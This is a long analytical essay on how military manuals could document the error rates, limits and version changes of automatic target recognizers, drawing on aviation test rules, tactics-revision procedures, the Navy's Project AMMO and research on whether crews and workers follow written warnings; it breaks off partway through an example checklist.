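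American regulators accept this reasoning under certain conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2008) allowed airlines to interpolate, or to calculate the effect of a changed variable, if the results were "substantially as accurate as the results of direct tests". A proposal by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the Federal Register (2001) went further and covered extrapolation, or estimating values beyond the tested range. It would let manufacturers extend takeoff and landing data to higher and lower airports without adding an arbitrary margin to the distances. Manufacturers would need a model of the propulsion system that covered all the conditions in which the airplane operates, supported by measurements of thrust in flight. They would also have to run certain takeoff tests within 3,000 feet of the highest altitude for which they wanted approval. The FAA later included a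 revised method for higher airports in its flight-test guidance.

A takeoff trial also produces more information than a recognition trial. Each takeoff gives a distance in meters, so a few are enough for a useful estimate. Under American guidance from the 1960s, only three takeoffs and three landings at a higher airfield were enough to verify such an extension. A recognition trial shows only whether the label was right or wrong, and even a very bad recognizer can get three labels right.

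### Whether a recognizer's errors vary smoothly

Some evidence favors a chart. In Shaya's tests, average accuracy fell steadily as the gap to the nearest training angle grew. A straight line between the averages for gaps of 15 and 45 degrees gives 41.5 percent at 30 degrees. The measured average was 39 percent, and an error of 2.5 points would be acceptable in a chart.

However, the crew flies at one particular angle with one particular recognizer, and the individual results at a 15-degree gap were spread over 36 points. A takeoff chart with that much scatter would be useless to a pilot. A chart of the average gap effect could still help developers decide which angles to add to the training data.

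A smooth average can also hide abrupt failures. For a single picture, the label is right up to some level of dust and then wrong. The error rate rises gradually only because different pictures fail at different levels. *CNS-Bench* (2025) uses generated pictures in which a disturbance grows continuously, so researchers can plot where a classifier's failures occur. Testers could use such a plot to place their trials at the levels where most labels change. Ordinary photographs are awkward for this purpose, as the work also shows, because some of the weather pictures in an existing test set sorted by disturbance also showed partly hidden objects. If the classifier gets one of those wrong, the weather may not be the cause.

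A recognizer can also fail between two conditions in which it tested well. *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) used computer-generated pictures of objects and drew the camera and lighting positions for training and testing from the same range. The networks still did not perform very well across that range, and subtle changes in viewpoint or lighting could make them fail. The researchers searched for such changes deliberately, so the results do not show how often a crew would meet one by chance. But because such failures exist, good results on both sides of an untested condition are weaker evidence that a recognizer will work there than that an airplane will.

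Interpolating along one condition would not be enough anyway, because the conditions combine. If each of the six changed the error rate by its own fixed amount, testers would need only 13 figures: one baseline and two corrections for each condition. If every pair of conditions could also interact, they would need 73, still far fewer than the 729 for every combination. But 13 may be too few for radar. Liu and colleagues point out that the imaging geometry can change the interference from the scene, so a correction for angle measured on open ground may be wrong in a factory yard.

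*Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) gives another example of how corrections can mislead. It tested a network on 30 ordinary objects in unusual poses under bright, medium and dark lighting. The network's median accuracy was 3.09 percent, and for the median object the largest difference between two lightings was 2.29 points. A network that is nearly always wrong has little accuracy left to lose, so these figures could understate how much lighting matters when the pose is normal. The lighting also affected which labels the network gave. For the median object, the lists of the 50 most common labels under different lighting overlapped by only about 47 percent. A table of accuracies would not show that change, although a crew would care whether the wrong label was "truck" or "tank".

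Interpolation makes no sense for some conditions. There is no tested point halfway between a city and a forest, so each kind of scene needs its own chart. Each model version also needs its own, because Rainey and colleagues' 50 networks performed differently at a steep angle when only the random start of training varied.

A chart of dust or viewing angle could still be defensible if it were limited to one kind of scene and one model version. It would be reasonable to borrow the airline standard that interpolated values should be about as accurate as direct tests. Testers would have to check this at points between those used to draw the chart, and each check would need dozens of trials of its own.

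### Coarser tables and worst-case figures

A writer who cannot fill 729 cells can use fewer. Mine hunters manage with at most 12 bottom types, so a small table is reasonable. Three conditions at two levels each make 8 cells. A determined program could complete the 472 clean trials those cells need for the 5 percent claim, or the 2,392 they need for the 1 percent claim.

However, each cell combines results from different conditions. Suppose the testers run half their "dust" trials in thin dust, with 5 kilometers of visibility, and half in thick dust, with 1 kilometer. The invented rates average to 85.5 percent detection and 7 percent false alarms. Where one vehicle in ten is a target, the crew would expect 58 percent of "target" labels to be right, but the actual share is 72 percent in thin dust and 47 percent in thick dust. The printed figure also depends on how much thick dust the testers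 had, which may bear little relation to how much the crew will meet.

The writer can avoid this optimism by printing only the worst value found under any condition. That is safe as long as the testers found the real worst case, but it keeps the crew from using the recognizer where it works well. Suppose the crew may act on a "target" label only if at least half of such labels are right, and it makes 20 flights over 1,000 vehicles each, 15 in clear air and 5 in thick dust. If the manual gives only the worst figure, 47 percent, the crew cannot act on the labels on any flight. On the 15 clear flights, the recognizer would have correctly labeled 1,425 targets and wrongly labeled 270 other vehicles as targets, so the share of correct labels would have been well above the required half.

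The waste grows with every condition the writer includes. In a new scene, even the best method in Liu and colleagues' comparison was right only about a third of the time. If the worst case has to cover new scenes, the printed figure will rule out almost any use, and the service will be under pressure to print something less cautious. A compromise is to print a separate worst case for each condition the crew can easily recognize, such as thick dust, and to leave out the finer differences.

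### Which form fits which kind of limit

Conditions that the crew can observe fit the existing formats best. A binding limitation works if the crew can measure the condition and someone with the authority has set the threshold. A small table works if the crew has time to consult it and a choice to make, such as whether to wait for a second sensor. A warning is enough for a single serious condition if it includes a rate.

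The base rate fits a table best of the conditions that the crew cannot observe, with a column for each of several values. An intelligence officer can estimate before the flight which column applies, although the estimate may be poor. A table with a row for each kind of scene would record the effect of the recognizer's reliance on the ground around a vehicle, at least for the scenes that somebody has tested, but would not explain it. When the crew has nothing to look up or measure, only a binding rule that always requires a second check avoids depending on someone to recognize the condition.

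A warning can cover an adversary's changes better than a figure can. A warning that the enemy may use decoys stays true when the enemy builds new ones, though it is as vague as the warning about dust. Testers can measure how often a known type of decoy fools the recognizer, and the manual can give that rate along with the decoy type and the test date. Stating an exact limit is risky, because an enemy who learns that crews must switch the recognizer off below 2 kilometers of visibility knows how much smoke to make. This is a reason to classify such a limitation.

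Nobody can put a rate on a failure that nobody has tested for. "The recognizer may fail in untested conditions" is true of all software and gives the crew nothing to do. The writer can instead reverse the rule and list what is permitted, as a flight clearance does:

> LIMITATION
> Crews shall use automatic recognition only over open ground, at depression angles from 15 to 30 degrees, and only to find the vehicle types listed below.

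Limiting use to tested conditions excludes many untested failures without naming them, but it also excludes many conditions in which the recognizer would have worked. The crew can check the ground and the angle, but not whether every vehicle it passes over is of a type tested with the recognizer. If an unlisted type drives by, the software may give it a listed label.

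## Can manuals be revised as fast as recognizers are retrained?

A limitation, warning or caution about a recognizer describes one version of the model, so after each retraining someone has to check every figure and warning in the manual against the new version. American forces review most tactics manuals every one to five years, but the Navy can reportedly retrain a mine recognizer and load it onto underwater drones within days.

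### One proposal on its way into a manual

Air Force Space Command described the process in detail in its 2016 instruction on developing tactics, which it certified as current in April 2018. The offices involved have probably changed since the command became the Space Force. Suppose a drone squadron followed the same rules, and in March one of its operators noticed that model version 4 often labels distant tractors as armored vehicles. She wants crews near farms to confirm distant contacts with a second sensor.

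1. She fills in a tactic improvement proposal. Her squadron's tactics office checks that the idea is useful and new, and that she has suggested a way to test it.
2. Reviewers at the group, the wing and the numbered air force (the level below the command's headquarters) add their opinions. A reviewer who disagrees records the objection, and the proposal still moves up.
3. The proposal reaches headquarters at least 30 days before an annual review board, which normally meets in October.
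4. The board recommends approving the tactic for immediate use, approving it subject to validation, passing it to the board for the combat air forces, or rejecting it. Headquarters makes the decision.
5. If the tactic needs validation, a team tries it out in an exercise, a smaller trial or a formal test. The command sorted this work into jobs of up to 90 days, up to a year, and longer.
6. The expert responsible for the manual writes the tactic into it. The command typically reviewed each manual every two years.

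If the board approves her proposal in mid-October and validation takes 90 days, the result arrives in mid-January, ten months after she noticed the problem. Her commander may then use the tactic before the text is printed. Once the document is approved, a unit has up to 120 days to train its instructors and evaluators and another 90 to prepare to teach and test the tactic. Even if the text came out immediately, those 210 days would run into late summer.

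Air Force Space Command also had an accelerated route for urgent needs, which a wing commander or more senior commander could open with a signed letter. The command allowed one working day to register the proposal, three for the reviews, five to hold a special board and one to send out the minutes after approval. These steps total ten working days, but the command set no deadlines for validating the tactic or writing it up.

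Air Force Special Operations Command's *AFSOC Weapons and Tactics Program* (2020) sets a similar calendar. Headquarters also holds one tactics board a year, and a specialist office has four weeks to recommend for or against each proposal entered in the command's database.

### Bulletins and interim changes

A tactic can be issued before the next edition of the manual. Air Force Space Command described two shorter documents for this, which differ mainly in how many people check them.

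| | Tactics bulletin | Flash bulletin |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Official update between editions | Information that will soon be out of date |
| Review within the command | Squadron, group, wing, numbered air force and headquarters | Experts in the field and the squadron commander |
| Final approval | Commander of the Air Force Warfare Center | Commander of the 561st Joint Tactics Squadron, which publishes the manuals |
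| Validation | Similar to the manual's, through tests, exercises or combat use | None specified |
| Status | Official | Unofficial |

After all the lower levels had reviewed a tactics bulletin, headquarters had six working days to agree or disagree with it. A flash bulletin skips most of these reviews. An expert drafts it, checks that existing documents do not already cover the point, and gets the squadron commander's agreement. The publishing squadron's commander can then release it. If it proves useful, it may later become a tactics bulletin.

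A flash bulletin is the obvious way to warn crews of a new recognizer fault, but it has the least authority of the three documents. Even the full manual does not bind a crew, and the bulletin is only unofficial advice from a squadron the reader may never have heard of.

Flight manuals can also be changed quickly. Naval authorities can issue an interim change by message, which crews enter in their copies until the next regular change replaces it. The Air Force issues urgent supplements to its flight manuals. These changes carry the same authority as the manual they amend, so they suit a binding rule such as a ban on automatic recognition beyond three kilometers. However, the engineers responsible for the manual must approve the rule, and they will want evidence for it.

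In 2008, the U.S. Navy intended to review each of its aviation tactics manuals every 24 months, in four phases: preparing for a conference, holding it, producing the text and distributing it. The NATIPs, the engineers' publications on weapons and mission systems, had no schedule. Engineers were to update and republish them electronically whenever the aircraft, a weapon or something else relevant changed. This arrangement is better for a recognizer because changes in the equipment prompt the updates. However, it sets no deadline for them, and the Navy did not specify whether a retrained model counts as a change.

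Manuals shared by several services can take the longest to revise. The Air Land Sea Space Application Center, which produces them, schedules its 29 manuals for review every one to five years and watches for major changes that would justify an earlier revision (*ALSSA Campaign Plan 2026-2027*, 2025). The plan lists the manual on combining different fighter aircraft twice, apparently once for each year, so the center can keep a manual on a yearly schedule when it sees the need.

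### Project AMMO

The Navy's effort to update recognizers faster began with mines. Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) develops, deploys and retrains the recognizers on underwater drones. In *DIU and CDAO Deploying AI for Strategic Impact*, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, names distribution shift as a frequent cause of new errors. A commercial developer would respond by adding data, retraining, retesting and sending out an update. On the Pentagon's divided secure networks, this process took six months and required people to fly hard drives from place to place.

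In 2022 the unit and the Navy chose five software companies to build tools to speed up the update cycle. The recognizers themselves came from other developers, such as Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, according to Edwards in *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers*. In an exercise in the fall of 2023, participants collected sensor data, trained new models against a wider range of threats and sent them back to the operators. The tools reportedly cut the time for an update by 97 percent. At that rate, a six-month update would take about five and a half days, which fits the unit's own phrase, "just a few days".

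Retraining matters here because seabeds differ from place to place, which is also why mine hunters classify them. Officials from the unit told Bloomberg in 2024 that the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii, and that the software has to adapt. Operators had begun sending new models to the drones when the drones surfaced, instead of taking them out of the water. The officials also said the recognizers had halved the time needed to search the seabed, shortened missions by two days, and reduced the number of sailors needed by ten.

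Domino Data Lab, one of the five companies, received a $16.5 million award through the Navy's project. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported the award and noted that the work was expanding beyond mines. A year later, while clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, the Navy gave Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026) quotes the company's chief operating officer, who claimed that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines "in a week rather than a year". A Navy spokesman had no immediate comment.

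The figures come from people with an interest in the project, and they do not all measure the same thing. The Defense Innovation Unit's six-month figure is for updating a model. Domino's *Mean time to effect* (2026) claims two reductions, from 12 months to 6 days for retraining and from 6 months to 6 days for deployment. It also describes a single "6 day cycle", but the two steps would take 12 days if deployment starts only when retraining ends. None of the three sources, Stone, Bloomberg and Domino, gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for any version, so the public evidence shows that updates became faster but not how much each one improved the recognizer.

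### How many versions fit into one edition

If developers completed a new version of a recognizer every six days, about 120 versions would appear during the two years between editions of a tactics manual. At 12 days per version, there would be about 60. At the old pace of six months per version, there would have been four, and a manual writer could plausibly have kept up.

The figure of 120 is an upper bound because it is based on retraining continually at the vendor's fastest claimed pace. The Navy will probably retrain only when it has new data or a new place to search, and some versions will never be fielded. The 24-month cycle comes from the rules for aviation manuals, and publications for underwater drones may follow a different one. The table compares the stated times with a six-day cycle.

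| Step | Stated time | Versions possible at six days each |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters review of a tactics bulletin | 6 working days | 1 |
| Accelerated board, from proposal to minutes | 10 working days | 2 |
| Preparing a unit to teach and test a new tactic | Up to 210 days | 35 |
| Wait between regular boards | 1 year | About 60 |
| Review of an Air Force or Navy tactics manual | 2 years | About 120 |
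| Review of a multi-service manual | 1 to 5 years | About 60 to 300 |

Even the headquarters' six-day review of a bulletin takes long enough for one version of the recognizer to be replaced, because six working days usually span eight calendar days. Training is harder to shorten than approval. A service can speed up approval by giving fewer people a veto, but instructors and their students still need time to learn what changed.

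Delaying retraining until the manual can be revised would be a poor remedy. When a drone moves to a rocky seabed, or the enemy lays a new type of mine, keeping the old recognizer may be the most dangerous option. If a crew had to wait two years for a retrained version, its manual would accurately describe a recognizer that no longer worked.

### What ties a version to its warning?

The forms themselves keep the software and the text apart. Air Force Space Command gave its personnel a table of which request to use for which change. The main entries are these:

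| What someone wants to change | Request to use |
|---|---|
| The way crews employ a system | Tactic improvement proposal |
| Files or settings used to identify or target a threat | Operational change request |
| A technical order | Technical manual change recommendation |
| A checklist | Checklist change request |
| Hardware or software | Modification proposal |

The operator with the tractor problem might need four of these requests. She would propose the second-sensor check on the first form. She would ask for a better recognizer on the second or the fifth, depending on whether her service treats a retrained model as a data file or as new software. Either is reasonable, because the model is a file of numbers that the equipment uses to identify threats, but changing it changes what the software does. She would need the third form if the false-alarm rate appears in the technical order, and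 the fourth for a checklist step.

Different offices handle these requests on different calendars, and the table does not make approval of one depend on completion of another. The recognizer can therefore change while the warning stays the same. Suppose version 5 no longer mistakes tractors for armored vehicles but often mistakes buses for them. Crews over farmland would keep making a check they no longer need, and crews over a town would trust the labels, having read no warning about buses. The old advice may also stay in print until the manual is rewritten, since Space Command's rule was to remove a tactic at the next rewrite after a unit decided it was no longer relevant.

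Several versions of a recognizer can also be in use at once, because a drone that receives its model on surfacing keeps the old one until it surfaces. If a unit has ten drones at sea, six may carry version 5 while four still carry version 4. A sailor comparing their contacts would need to know which drone found each one and which version it carried. A single set of error rates in the manual would be wrong for some of the drones, whichever version it described.

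Air Force Space Command's acquisition documents had to require a basic set of tactics before the command accepted a new system for operations. These tactics did not need the detail or formal approval of a full manual. For software changes to existing systems, the command only listed developing new tactics among its program's goals. A service could extend the rule for new systems to every retrained model, so that nobody could load a new version onto a drone until someone had approved a page on its limits.

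For that rule to work in practice, the display would have to show the version number, and every figure in the text would have to be labeled with the version it applies to. A crew that saw "version 5" on the screen and "version 4" on the page would at least know that the page was out of date. Electronic manuals could select the right page automatically, provided that a page for the new version had been written.

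### A bulletin with every version

The developer could ship a bulletin with each new version of the recognizer. A 300-page manual doesn't have to be rewritten because the false-alarm rate in dust has gone from 10 to 8 percent. Software could fill in the bulletin's table from the test results, and each new table could replace the last, so crews would not have to collect the whole series.

This would solve the printing problem but not the testing problem. The small table in the previous section had 8 cells and needed 472 clean trials to support a claim that the error rate in each cell was below 5 percent. Separate trials for missed targets and false alarms double that number to 944. At 100 trials a day, testing takes more than nine days, so version 6 would arrive before the testers finished version 5. Testing all 120 versions for a two-year edition would take about 113,000 trials, or roughly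 three years of daily work.

Developers can check a new version without flying new trials by running it on stored pictures, which takes minutes, and comparing its labels with the old model's. Every release should include this check, which is a good way to find out whether retraining broke something that used to work. But stored pictures only cover conditions already recorded, and developers often retrain because of a new seabed or a new mine. Developers who use the same pictures to choose among versions will also, in time, select models that happen to suit those pictures. They then need to add pictures they have not seen, and collecting them takes longer than six days.

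Issuing a bulletin only when something important has changed would save reading as well as checking. Suppose the rule is to issue one when the false-alarm rate moves by at least 2 percentage points. If testers compare each version only with the one before, they can miss a slow drift. A rate that starts at 2 percent and rises by half a point with every version reaches 7 percent after ten versions without triggering a bulletin. In clear air, with a detection rate of 95 percent and one vehicle in ten a target, the share of "target" labels that are correct would have fallen from 84 to 60 percent. Testers should instead compare each version with the last figures that crews received, which would trigger the first bulletin at the fourth version.

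Even that comparison needs large samples. With 100 non-target vehicles, a change in the error rate from 2 to 4 percent means two more errors, which could easily be chance. With samples that small, a service would either miss real changes of this size or send out bulletins about changes that hadn't happened.

Reading 120 bulletins at ten minutes each would take a crew member 20 hours over two years, which is tolerable. Keeping track of what still applies is probably harder. If a crew learns in spring to distrust the label "tank" near farms, and in summer that rule is replaced by one about bus stations, the crew has to forget the first rule as well as learn the second. Crews would have less to keep track of if stable rules, such as always checking with a second sensor before firing, stayed in the manual and the bulletins contained only the figures that change.

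A possible compromise is to let the amount of checking depend on the use. A new version that only ranks sonar pictures for a sailor to review could go out with test results on stored pictures and a flash bulletin. A version whose labels lead more directly to an attack would wait for fresh trials and an approved manual page. The Navy's leaders may be reluctant to accept that delay, because its AI strategy of July 2026, as Domino describes it, measures success by the time from raw data to an operational effect. Documenting a model's new errors would add to that time.

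### When secrecy stops the text

A bulletin also has to reach the people who need it. Air Force Space Command posted the outcome of proposals on a secret network, and some proposals were classified even higher. This secrecy is reasonable because an enemy can exploit a limit he knows about. But the drone receives its new model whether or not the sailor beside it can access the network that holds the bulletin. Project AMMO's tools sped up the delivery of models through the Pentagon's secure networks, but the published accounts do not describe a similar improvement for bulletins.

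The Navy's Mark 6 exploder is an old example of the danger. It was designed to detonate a submarine's torpedo beneath a ship when it sensed the ship's magnetic field. According to the usual historical account, the Navy developed it in great secrecy between the world wars and tested it with only two live shots, in 1926, one of which failed. Its engineers wrote a manual but withheld it from the fleet for security reasons, and submarine crews had little chance to practice with the device before the war. Many torpedoes then exploded too early or not at all. One cause was that the Earth's magnetic field varies by location, so an exploder that worked in one ocean could malfunction in another. In June 1943, a year and a half into the war, Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered the submarines under his command to disable the magnetic feature.

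Distributing the manual would not have been enough, because its writers could not warn of faults they had not found. Secrecy and small budgets had limited testing, and too few people outside the design team had used the exploder to discover how it failed. A recognizer's faults could also go unnoticed if only its developers may see its error rates. Crews are the people most likely to notice that a new version has started labeling fish traps as mines, but they can't report this as a change unless they know how the previous version labeled them.

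## Do readers notice, remember and follow written warnings?

Even a correct, timely bulletin prevents nothing unless the drone crew reads it, remembers it when dust rises and confirms the contact with a second sensor. Psychologists have studied these steps for decades, mostly with consumers and product labels. There is less research on industrial workers, reactor operators and pilots, and some of it contradicts the advice from the consumer studies.

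### Where a warning can fail

The usual model of how warnings work, C-HIP (communication-human information processing), is a chain of stages, any of which can block a warning's effect. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002), a review of experiments, describes the stages. A source, such as a manufacturer, sends a message through a channel, such as a label. The receiver has to pay attention to the message, understand it, hold beliefs that let him accept it, be motivated to comply, and act. *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) divides attention into turning to the warning and then staying with it long enough to take it in.

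The examples in the table are invented.

| Stage | How a warning about dust might fail |
|---|---|
| Notice | Nobody in the crew opens the page |
| Keep reading | The reader sees the heading and skips to the next procedure |
| Understand | The reader thinks "dust" means a dust storm, not haze |
| Believe | The labels seemed right on the last ten dusty flights |
| Be motivated | The target may escape during a second check |
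| Act | The second sensor is busy elsewhere |

If nine readers in ten pass each of the six stages, 53 percent (0.9⁶) comply. A crew also has to remember the warning, because it reads the manual long before the flight. If half the readers remember it, the share who comply falls to 27 percent. Printing the warning so large that everyone notices it would raise that share to 30 percent, while improving recall to nine in ten would raise it to 48 percent.

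Experiments seldom measure whether people follow a warning. Wogalter and colleagues would prefer to test every warning by watching whether people comply in real life, but this is often too expensive or risky. Researchers often ask people how dangerous a product seems or what they would do instead. Few warnings in use have been tested at all.

### Signal words and stated consequences

People consistently rate "danger" as the strongest of the common signal words and "notice" as the weakest. The difference between "warning" and "caution" is less clear to them, according to nine publications that Wogalter and colleagues cite. American military manuals rely on these two words to distinguish danger to people from danger to equipment.

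Workers who use written procedures do not necessarily know the difference between "caution" and "warning" either. In *Symbol Designs And Signal Words*, Peres, Thomas and Tharpe found that few of the workers they asked could define the two words correctly. They conclude that procedure writers should spend their time on something other than choosing the right word. That may go too far for a military manual, whose readers may have to learn the definitions for an examination. But the finding is a good reason to state in the text that someone could die, rather than leave the reader to infer it from the heading.

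The evidence for stating consequences explicitly is better. Wogalter and colleagues contrast the explicit warning "Severe lung injury can result" with the vaguer "You could be injured". They report that explicit warnings lead people to see more danger, understand the hazard better, intend to be more careful and use more protective equipment. Of these results, only equipment use is a measure of behavior.

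A meta-analysis of 24 studies on e-cigarettes found a similar result. UNC Hussman's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions* reports that warnings about particular health harms generally discouraged vaping more than warnings about addiction did. However, addiction is also a consequence, so this is not a clean comparison of explicit and vague wording.

Most of this research studies warnings about risks to the reader, but a crew that trusts a wrong label is more likely to kill someone else than to be hurt itself. Warnings work better when they concern the reader personally, and in one experiment even adding the participant's name raised compliance. It is unclear whether a warning about civilians or friendly soldiers motivates a crew as strongly as one about its own safety, though many soldiers would presumably dread killing a comrade at least as much as being hurt.

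### Front page or procedure?

Wogalter and colleagues call the findings on where to place warnings in instructions "equivocal". Some experiments favored putting them before the instructions, while Frantz's favored putting them among the instructions. The University of Michigan's *Product warning labels* reports that a much larger share of Frantz's subjects read and followed the safety procedures when he moved the warnings from a separate section into the directions for use.

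Frantz's explanation is that the usual guidelines assume people are looking for safety information. Someone with a new product is more likely to be looking for the next step, and a box of warnings is easy to skip because it doesn't contain that step. A crew in a hurry seems even more likely to skip it.

Putting the warning on the object itself works even better, at least for getting people to notice it. In one experiment, 98 percent of participants noticed a warning on a file cabinet. For a recognizer, the equivalent place is the display, not the manual.

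### Repeated warnings

The more often people encounter a warning, the less likely they are to notice it the next time. Familiarity with a product also makes it seem less hazardous. *Why Warnings Fail* (2004), an article in the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety, plausibly attributes this to users learning from experience that warnings are frequent and accidents are few. Immediate and certain consequences change behavior more than delayed and uncertain ones. This is probably why "Out of Order" is among the most effective signs, since anyone who ignores it finds out at once that the machine doesn't work.

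If ignoring a warning causes an accident on one flight in 200, a crew that ignores it for 100 flights has about a 61 percent chance of having no accident, and may conclude that the warning was exaggerated. Experience is even more misleading with a recognizer, because a crew that never learns what it hit may count its mistakes as successes.

The size of the effect is hard to estimate. *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall* (Sathar, Dalvie and Rother, 2016) describes surveys of Australian smokers about new graphic warnings on cigarette packets. The share who recalled the warnings without prompting was 14 percent in 2006, when they were introduced, 9 percent in 2007 and 12 percent in 2008. The review attributes the drop to a loss of novelty, but the recovery a year later does not fit that explanation well.

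Wogalter and Brelsford found that people learned more about the hazards of alcohol from rotating warning labels than from a single label. The e-cigarette analysis also recommends multiple, rotating warnings. An instructor can use a different example each time he teaches a rule, even though the writer of a binding manual cannot reword the rule every month.

The evidence on the number of warnings is more indirect than the evidence on repeating a warning. Experiments show that visual clutter near a warning affects how quickly people find it, and other warnings on the same page add to that clutter.

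### Workers who follow procedures

Much of the advice on how warnings should look comes from consumer research. Hendricks, Peres and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Hazard Statement Design Elements in Procedures*, tested whether that advice also works in procedures for high-risk jobs. In a laboratory study and a realistic simulation, they varied the design of the warnings and recorded whether participants took the precaution.

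Neither a box around the warning nor highlighting improved adherence. An alert icon, such as a yellow triangle with an exclamation mark, reduced adherence in both experiments. Adding more of these elements to the same warning had no positive effect.

In Texas A&M's *Use of alert icons shown to worsen worker adherence to hazard statements*, Peres said that the first experiment was only meant to try out the method, and that she wanted more data before presenting such a surprising result. Her team has since repeated the finding in other studies, but she wants other researchers to repeat it in different environments and with different procedures. Nobody has established why the icon makes workers less likely to follow hazard statements. Perhaps they have learned that the box with the icon never contains the next action.

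Even if the result holds only for certain tasks, it undermines the assumption that making a warning more conspicuous can do no harm. Before putting a triangle beside every limit of a recognizer, a manual writer should test whether the triangles make crews more likely to follow those limits.

### Reactor operators and their cautions

Reactor operators resemble weapon crews more closely than consumers do, because they are licensed, train in simulators and use written procedures in emergencies. Fuchs, Engelschall and Imlay examined the procedures of nine plants for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Human Engineering Guidelines for Use in Preparing Emergency Operating Procedures* (1981). All nine plants had procedures with commands hidden in cautions or notes, and with cautions that were not directly before the steps they applied to.

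One procedure included a step to reset the plant's safety-injection signals. The caution below that step listed two groups of these signals that operators must not reset. An operator working from top to bottom could have reset those groups before reading the caution.

Another caution contained a decision with three conditions. After an automatic safety signal, operators were not to reduce the emergency flow of water to the reactor unless:

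- the coolant would stay at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below boiling
- the water returning to the reactor was steady in temperature or cooling
- the water level in the pressurizer (the tank that controls the system's pressure) was between 28 and 57 percent

Fuchs and colleagues suggested making each condition a numbered step. At each step the operator checks one reading and either continues or jumps to another step. He reaches the instruction to adjust the valves only if all three readings allow it, so he no longer has to remember three conditions at once. A crew faces much the same problem with a recognizer whose labels are reliable only in clear air, where targets are common, and with one model version.

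They also recommended moving explanations of how the plant works from the emergency procedures to training. In an emergency, an operator needs to know what to do, and it is too late to learn why.

These findings come from inspecting documents rather than counting mistakes. Fuchs and colleagues reasonably argue that the defects could lead to errors, but they do not show how many errors better cautions would prevent. *Action Steps With Warnings Cautions And Notes*, a guide for procedure writers, cites an industry study that attributed a quarter of human-performance events to a failure to provide proper warnings and cautions. Such judgments are easy to make after an accident, when the missing warning is obvious, and they do not show that the workers would have followed it.

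The plants' procedures did not improve quickly. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 86-64, Supplement 1* (1987) still described deficiencies in the plants' programs for upgrading their procedures. *Task HF4*, also from the NRC, describes team inspections at 28 plants, after which the agency planned to inspect the rest but set no new requirements.

Operators also have to learn how long a caution stays in force. *Q73 — EOP Continuous Caution Definition*, a question on a study site for reactor operators, is about a caution placed before the first step of an emergency procedure. The correct answer is that the caution applies to that step and may also apply to later ones. A drone crew would need the same rule for a caution about dust, since the air may be clear at takeoff and dusty an hour later.

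### What the military studies cover

The most encouraging military result comes from PIMO (Presentation of Information for Maintenance and Operations), an Air Force project that Fuchs and colleagues summarize. It set rules for sentence length, verbs, part names and page format in maintenance procedures. A typical instruction was a command verb followed by its object. Inaba, who worked on the project, found that such procedures could reduce maintenance errors to nearly zero.

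A mechanic can keep the page open beside the engine, so the result supports clear procedures that people consult while they work, but not warnings they have to remember.

Studies of flight manuals have concentrated on how warnings look. *Effects of conspicous print, pictorial icons and color coding*, a thesis, varied the color, icons and borders of warnings from the F-16 flight manual in an experiment at the Turkish Air Force Academy. Sathar and colleagues describe another study, in which 54 Turkish military pilots matched symbols to warning messages. More than 85 percent understood the skull and crossbones and a picture of a plane with a broken wing. The pilots could see both the symbol and the message, so the study does not show whether a pilot would remember the warning in flight. It also seems hard to express some warnings as symbols, such as a warning that most of a recognizer's labels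 will be wrong where targets are scarce.

### Does training make the difference?

Consumers glance at a label once, if at all. Armed forces train and test their crews on the manual, and an instructor can explain the difference between a warning and a caution in five minutes. On this view, most of the consumer findings have little bearing on crews.

There is good evidence that training adds knowledge. Hutchinson, Luria and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of industry risk level on safety training outcomes*, combined 100 samples from workplaces in many industries. Training improved everything they measured, but by very different amounts. It raised safety knowledge by 0.87 standard deviations, which puts the average trained worker ahead of about 81 percent of untrained workers if scores follow a bell curve. It raised participation, meaning voluntary efforts such as helping to improve safety,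 by 0.25 standard deviations, which puts the average trained worker ahead of about 60 percent. The effect on compliance with safety rules was between these two.

A crew could therefore score well on an exam about the recognizer's limits and still improve much less at checking contacts. Research on the effects of training is also less settled than training's long use suggests. Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues introduced their 2025 meta-analysis of 157 studies, *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?*, by noting that organizational research had yet to examine critically how far safety training affects outcomes.

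Results also vary between similar training courses. Sathar and colleagues describe two experiments in which Lesch taught people what hazard symbols mean. Training improved comprehension in both, but afterward 88 percent of the younger participants' answers were correct in the first experiment and only 43 percent in the second.

People can also forget their training. In 1981, reactor operators had three years of training and plant experience when they qualified, but afterward they seldom practiced each emergency procedure more than once a year. Fuchs and colleagues list an operator's false belief that he remembers the procedure as a separate cause of error. Such an operator is probably harder to help than one who knows he has forgotten, because he has no reason to look up the procedure.

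*Designing for Knowledge Generalization in Medical Device Instructions Among Health Care Professionals*, an interview and observation study, found that experienced staff skip instructions they consider obvious and can miss safety information as a result. A crew that knows version 4 well might likewise skim the page on version 5.

Training probably removes the confusion over signal words, and it gives crews a reason to read the manual. It is less likely to prevent habituation, since trained people see the same warnings more often than anyone else. Its greatest advantage may be practice. Wogalter and colleagues consider training especially important when a warning calls for an immediate or complex response, citing power-plant operators as an example. A crew that has confirmed twenty contacts in dust in a simulator does not have to rely only on remembering the written warning.

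### When the dust rises

Reactor operators are trained to respond to an alarm by fetching the matching procedure and following it. No alarm sounds when dust gradually thickens, so the crew has to notice the change, remember that it matters and stop trusting the recognizer's label, even though the label looks the same as before. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission cautions manufacturers not to expect even well-written instructions to overcome "unreasonable demands on consumer memory". Soldiers have more training than consumers, but they also have to remember the warning under fire.

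Following Fuchs and colleagues, the writer could turn the warning into steps on the crew's checklist. The numbers here continue the invented example:

1. Check the model version on the display. If it is not version 4, go to step 4.
2. Check the briefing sheet. If fewer than one vehicle in ten is likely to be a target, go to step 4.
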